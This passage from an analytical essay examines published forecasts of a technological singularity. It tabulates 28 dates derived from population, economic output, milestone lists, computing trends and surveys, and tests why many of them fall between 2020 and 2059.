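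Fomin and Modis, who both expect a slowdown, also use population growth in incompatible ways. Fomin uses the total number of people, which would put the peak of change in the 2080s. Modis compares complexity with the number of people added each year, which peaks in 1997 on his fitted curve. He finds that complexity follows about 23 to 25 years later, roughly the time a newborn takes to grow up and contribute. That would put the peak of change in the early 2020s. Modis acknowledges that the resemblance does not prove causation.

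Weak productivity growth is better evidence of a slowdown, because statisticians measure it without choosing milestones. But productivity can lag behind technology. LePoire notes that personal computers took about ten years to raise workers' productivity. If AI takes as long, productivity figures from the mid-2020s will be a poor guide to its eventual effect.

The evidence for acceleration since 2024 comes mainly from AI. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI models complete in half of attempts, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A later correction lowered the recent lengths by up to a fifth, or about a third of one doubling.

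*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a team from the Wharton business school that modelled METR's data in early 2026. The next model released overtook the team's predicted curve. The essay recommends studying the process behind a trend instead of assuming that the trend is about to level off. An epidemiologist, for example, can estimate when an epidemic will slow from how fast it spreads and how many people can still catch it. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much technology remains to be discovered.

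The AI results count against the claim that technological progress in general has already slowed, but they don't show that it will keep accelerating. Kurzweil can regard AI as the next in his series of S-curves. AI can also fit Modis's view, since he expects it to have a greater impact than the internet and to bring the last period of rapid progress before a slowdown.

### What would settle the question

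The next milestone after AI could distinguish between the forecasts if people agreed on how to identify that milestone. The table starts from Modis's date of 2023 for AI.

| Assumption | Gap after 2023 | Next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps shrink by 2.1 times, as on Modis's 2002 exponential | 13 years | 2036 |
| Milestone rate follows total population | 20 years | 2043 |
| Modis's 2026 logistic curve | 27 years | 2050 |

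These dates are only seven years apart, which is less than the range of plausible dates for the AI milestone. The gap between that milestone and the next would be more informative, because it is about 6 years on the exponential curve and 35 on the logistic one. On the exponential curve, all the remaining milestones would arrive by about 2048, before the next milestone on the logistic curve.

We could find out sooner from measurements that don't depend on a list. If acceleration is spreading beyond computing, productivity should grow faster than it did in the late twentieth century, and its growth rate should keep rising for a decade or more rather than jump once and level off. If LePoire is right about a slowdown, skills and equipment should stay useful for longer. Cheap, plentiful energy would also help identify the limit, because it should speed change up again if energy was the limit but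 not if institutions were.

Nazaretyan's forecast is harder to test because either collapse or a new stage would confirm it. It would fail if the middle decades of the century passed with only gradual change.

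## Why the dates cluster, and how tightly

Authors have used population figures, economic records, lists of events, computer prices and questionnaires to date the singularity, and many of them have arrived at a year between 2020 and 2059. That agreement would be impressive if they had worked independently and were dating the same thing. A fair test of the agreement also has to include the dates outside that range.

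*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) collects several less familiar dates. Gerald Hawkins devised a formula for "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thinking, from only five data points. Each gap between mindsteps is a quarter of the one before, which puts mindsteps in 1543, 1926, 2021 and 2045 and the end of the series in 2053. Robin Hanson modelled investment and found that the economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth "near the year 2150" if savings rates kept rising as they had in the past. Korotayev adds that Rein Taagepera had already derived a singularity date of 2005 from the estimates of world output available in 1976.

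The table gives each author's main date for each data set. Where an author gave a range, the date is the midpoint, rounded down, as Armstrong did with AI predictions. Surveys appear under the year they were run, and the lead time for Panov's 2064 date runs from 2005, when he published his list. A negative lead time means the date had already passed.

| Author | Published | Evidence | Last data point | Date | Stated error | Lead time (years) |
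|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, first version | 1909 | Phases of history | 1900 | 1921 | — | 12 |
| Grinchenko | 2001 | Evolutionary steps | — | 1981 | — | −20 |
| Good | 1970 | Computing | — | 1993 | ± 10 | 23 |
| Panov, whole list | 2005 | Panov list | 1991 | 2004 | ± 15 | −1 |
| Taagepera | 1976 | Output | — | 2005 | — | 29 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | 2006 | Output | 1973 | 2005 | — | −1 |
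| Bellina and colleagues | 2025 | Panov list | 1991 | 2016 | ± 3 | −9 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Computing | — | 2017 | 2005–2030 | 24 |
| Adams, second version | 1909 | Phases of history | — | 2025 | — | 116 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Computing | — | 2025 | 2020s | 27 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | Population | 1958 | 2026 | ± 5.5 | 66 |
| Modis | 2002 | Modis–Kurzweil list | 1995 | 2026 | — | 24 |
| Korotayev | 2018 | Panov list | 1991 | 2027 | — | 9 |
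| Korotayev | 2018 | Modis–Kurzweil list | 1995 | 2029 | — | 11 |
| Yakovenko | 2025 | Population | 2023 | 2030 | — | 5 |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | Computing | — | 2036 | — | 51 |
| Schmidhuber | 2006 | Historical events | 2000 | 2040 | — | 34 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2013 | Survey | — | 2040 | — | 27 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Computing | — | 2045 | — | 40 |
| Roodman | 2020 | Output | 2019 | 2047 | 2031–2063 | 27 |
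| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Survey | — | 2047 | — | 24 |
| Johansen and Sornette | 2001 | Population and shares | 1999 | 2052 | ± 10 | 51 |
| Hawkins | 2002 | Mindsteps | 1926 | 2053 | — | 51 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 2025 | Modis–Kurzweil list | 1995 | 2058 | ± 18 | 33 |
| Panov, human history | 2005 | Panov list | 1991 | 2064 | — | 59 |
| Nottale and colleagues | 2000 | Economic crises | 1975 | 2080 | ± 30 | 80 |
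| Bellina and colleagues | 2025 | Population | 2020 | 2084 | — | 59 |
| Hanson | 1998 | Savings rates | — | 2150 | — | 152 |

### How tight the cluster is

Sixteen of the 28 dates, or 57 per cent, fall between 2020 and 2059. Eight are earlier and four are later. The median is about 2030, and the middle half of the dates run from 2017 to 2047. Anyone who quoted only the sixteen would report a spread of 33 years, from 2025 to 2058, instead of the full table's 229.

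A cluster this loose needs little explanation. Of the 28 dates, 22 were published in 1993 or later. Someone writing in 2005 who picked a year at random from the next sixty would have a two-in-three chance of picking one from 2020 to 2059.

The dates in Sandberg's overview cluster even less. He gives six specific years: 1925, 2000, about 2010, 2053, about 2080 and about 2150. Only Hawkins's 2053 lies between 2020 and 2059. The 1925 date is LePoire's inflection point for physics, and 2000 is Kapitza's for world population. The 2010 date comes from Robert Aunger, who studied how systems control flows of energy. He expected a transition to start around then and last 20 to 25 years, but argued that no technological singularity would follow.

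These three are missing from the table because none is a t* or a year given for an explosion. Sandberg's sample also understates the cluster, since he was classifying models by how they work and left out the years calculated by von Foerster and by Johansen and Sornette. Even so, collecting models for their mechanisms gives a much wider range of dates than collecting dates near 2045.

### Is there one process behind the measures?

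Korotayev suggests that population and milestones reflect a single process of accelerating development. If so, different measures should give about the same t*, and new data should not move it much. His dates of 2027 for population, 2027 for the Panov list and 2029 for the Modis–Kurzweil list fit that prediction well.

The other dates in the table vary more. Fits to population give dates from 2026 to 2084, fits to output from 2005 to 2047, and fits to the Panov list from 2004 to 2064. Because fits to the same record differ by decades, the close match between Korotayev's three dates depends on which fits he compares. Seven of the fitted dates have a stated error range. Four of those ranges include the years from 2050 to 2062, and the other three end by 2032.

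Johansen and Sornette's calculations show how two measures can agree because of the method. With a plain power law, they got 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P index of American shares. When they added shrinking waves to the formula, they got 2056 for population and 2053 for the Dow. Population and share prices agree fairly well with either formula, but the second gives dates 15 to 22 years earlier.

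Bellina and colleagues object that Korotayev equates a hyperbola in the number of people with a hyperbola in the rate at which milestones arrive. On a simple hyperbola with t* = 2027, population doubles between 1827 and 1927 because the time left to 2027 halves, from 200 years to 100. Over the same century, Korotayev's equation for the Panov list adds only about 1.3 milestones to the total. Bellina and colleagues conclude that different processes produced the two patterns.

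Korotayev also notes this mathematical difference and offers an answer. If the milestone rate is proportional to population, as Fomin's work suggests, the two curves must share a t* even though one describes a total and the other a rate. The objection still means that similar equations are not enough to establish a common process, but it doesn't rule one out within human history, the only period to which Fomin's link can apply.

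Sandberg also notes that in growth models, even slightly increasing returns tend to produce either a finite t* or growth faster than exponential. Many unrelated processes have increasing returns, so finding a hyperbola in two records is weak evidence that they have the same cause.

The timing of the slowdown is better evidence than the dates. Korotayev puts the turning point for both population and output in 1973. Statisticians were measuring both fairly well by then, so this agreement doesn't depend on guesses about ancient incomes. It supports a link between population and output, but not a singularity in the 2020s.

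### The arithmetic of hyperbolas

The date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity depends mostly on its growth rate at the end of the data. The 1960 population curve was growing by about 1.45 per cent a year when its data ended in 1958, which put the date 69 years later (1 divided by 0.0145). A rate of 2 per cent would have put it in 2008, and a rate of 1 per cent in 2058. Population and output have grown by a few per cent a year since the middle of the twentieth century, so a hyperbola that matches recent growth will usually reach infinity within a few decades of its last data point.

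This explanation predicts that t* will move later as new data arrive, unless growth keeps accelerating as the curve requires. Two fits to population data match this prediction closely. Von Foerster's data ended in 1958 and gave a t* 68 years later. Bellina and colleagues used data up to 2020 and got a t* 64 years later. Between the two fits, the end of the data moved by 62 years and t* moved by 58. If population had stayed on the 1960 curve, the later fit would have given the original date.

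Yakovenko's date of 2030 is an exception because it comes only seven years after his last count. He drew a line through the data from 1800 onwards, and most of that period came before the slowdown, so the recent figures had little influence on the result.

In lists of events, t* depends on the last gap between events rather than on a growth rate. Hawkins's last two mindsteps are 383 years apart, and each later gap is a quarter of the one before. The remaining gaps therefore add up to a third of 383 years, or about 128, so his series, whose last event was in 1926, ends in 2053. The Modis–Kurzweil and Panov lists give dates in the same part of the twenty-first century, from gaps of 45 and 41 years in the late twentieth. If Hawkins had added a mindstep for computers in 1970 and kept the factor of four, his date would have been 1984.

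Arithmetic explains most of the fitted dates better than a shared process does. But it cannot explain Kurzweil's 2045 or the survey results, which did not come from fitting a hyperbola.

### Lead times

Armstrong and Sotala found a preference in AI predictions for dates 16 to 25 years ahead. If this preference explained the whole cluster, most dates in the table would have similar lead times, and later authors would name later years.

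The seven dates from computing and surveys nearly fit this pattern, and five of them have lead times of 23 to 27 years. The 2023 survey came 53 years after Good's 1970 estimate, and the date it gives is 54 years later than his. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy noticed a similar drift in a chart of AI forecasts, where the median seemed to move about one year later each year.

The match is partly luck, because other surveys would have given a different result. According to AI Impacts, surveys before 2016 put the date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI between 2035 and 2050. For machines doing every task, the 2016 conference survey gave 2061, 45 years away, and the 2024 survey gave 2042, 18 years away. If researchers were choosing dates a comfortable number of years away, their forecast would not have moved 19 years earlier in the eight years between those surveys.

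Solomonoff's and Kurzweil's lead times are also longer, at 51 and 40 years. Solomonoff's year is very uncertain. He gave one to fifty years for the theory, and AI Impacts reports that he expected the machine to take another ten or fifteen, so his estimates allow any date from 1996 to 2050.

The explanation fails for the other 21 dates. Their lead times range from −20 to 152 years, and only Modis's and Roodman's fall between 23 and 27. Across the whole table, the median date is 2040 both for estimates published from 1993 to 2006 and for those published from 2013 to 2025. If the lead time were constant, the median for the second group would be about twenty years later than for the first.

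The 1960 estimate is the hardest to explain by a shared preference for dates a certain number of years away. Von Foerster and his students named a year in the 2020s, 66 years ahead and far outside the usual range. They got it by fitting a curve to population data, and its distance follows from how fast population was then growing. Later authors reached the same decade when it was much closer, so a preference for a certain distance cannot explain why their dates agree with the 1960 one.

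Readers' interests may still affect which dates become well known. A reader in 2005 had more reason to care about 2045 than about 1981 or 2150. If dates that have passed or are very remote drop out of discussion, the rest would look more tightly clustered than the full set. The table is consistent with this, but it can't measure how much attention each date received.

### Matching different events

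Sandberg distinguishes nine meanings of "technological singularity", including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, an inflection point and infinite progress. He thinks few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, although it is the literal meaning of every t* in the table. The sixteen dates between 2020 and 2059 are for different events, including infinite population, infinite output, an infinite rate of milestones, a cheap computer that matches a brain, and machines that can do most jobs.

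If loose matching contributes to the cluster, we should expect authors to treat dates as agreeing even when the events differ or the years are far apart. Korotayev points out that his date, 2029, is the same as one Kurzweil had recently proposed. In a footnote he explains that Kurzweil was forecasting when people would become immortal, which Korotayev thinks "can well be considered as a sort of singularity". Johansen and Sornette write that their results "confirm and extend" the 1960 analysis, although their date is 26 years later than the one it gave.

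Johansen and Sornette also had to reconcile a singularity in 2052 with population growth that had peaked in 1970. They argue that real systems round off a singularity before reaching it, and that the 80-year gap is only about 4 per cent of the period they studied. This is a reasonable explanation for an early slowdown. But 80 years is too wide a margin for judging whether the published dates agree, because 26 of the 28 dates in the table fall within 80 years of 2052.

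Close pairs of dates also occur easily by chance. If ten people each picked a year at random from the same century, the chance that at least two picks fell within two years of each other would be about 92 per cent. Korotayev notes that Panov's 2004 is very close to the 2005 that he and Malkov found for output, and that Adams's 2025 is not far from 2027. Both observations are correct, but they support different dates for the singularity.

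### A consensus that nobody had calculated

Nazaretyan's work shows how retelling can enlarge a cluster of dates. In a 2015 article he wrote that Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil had independently found that the intervals between major transitions shrink in a geometric progression. Two years later he described a "nearly unanimous" result around the middle of the twenty-first century. But Korotayev found that Snooks and Kurzweil had not extrapolated a hyperbola, and that Panov's date for the whole list of transitions was 2004.

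Panov's separate date of 2064 for human history comes closest to supporting Nazaretyan's claim. A reader of the 2017 article would think that several researchers had found the same date, but at most one of the three had calculated a t* near the middle of the century. Nazaretyan may have made an honest mistake, since Kurzweil's famous year and his graph appear in the same book. But Nazaretyan adds no new calculation, so citing him does not provide further evidence of a consensus.

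### How many estimates are independent

Several authors in the table used the same data. If shared data explained the cluster, dates from the same source should lie close together, and the agreement should weaken once each source counts only once. Grouping the 28 dates by source leaves twelve bodies of evidence:

| Body of evidence | Dates | Median, rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 2026, 2030, 2052, 2084 | 2041 |
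| World output | 2005, 2005, 2047 | 2005 |
| Modis–Kurzweil list | 2026, 2029, 2058 | 2029 |
| Panov list | 2004, 2016, 2027, 2064 | 2021 |
| Computing | 1993, 2017, 2025, 2036, 2045 | 2025 |
| Surveys | 2040, 2047 | 2043 |
| Adams's phases | 1921, 2025 | 1973 |
| Grinchenko's steps | 1981 | 1981 |
| Schmidhuber's events | 2040 | 2040 |
| Hawkins's mindsteps | 2053 | 2053 |
| Nottale's crises | 2080 | 2080 |
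| Hanson's savings rates | 2150 | 2150 |

Dates from the same source are often decades apart, because the choice of method and of the last data point matters so much. Seven of the twelve medians (58 per cent) fall between 2020 and 2059, almost the same share as before. Shared data therefore make the cluster look better supported than it is, but they do not create it. They also can't explain why 2045 is close to 2029, because Kurzweil plotted Modis's list but took his date from computing power.

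Twelve is still too high. Most of the early output figures come from population estimates, so the output and population records are largely the same data. Everyone who compiled a list of events relied on historians' judgements about what mattered, and Panov took part of his list from scholars who had already argued that history was accelerating.

The authors were also in contact with one another. Hanson gave Johansen and Sornette their output data. Moravec built a growth model on Vinge's essay, and he and Vinge discussed it with Kurzweil. A journal asked five members of its editorial board, including Modis, to review Kurzweil's 2005 book.

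A stricter count leaves about five independent kinds of evidence: population and output together (median date 2030), lists of events (2027), computing (2025), surveys (2043) and Hanson's savings rates (2150). Four of the five medians fall between 2025 and 2043, but the individual dates are much more spread out. Those from population and output run from 2005 to 2084, and those from events run from 1921 to 2080. The surveys are only partly independent of the computing evidence, since the researchers who answered them knew how fast computers were improving.
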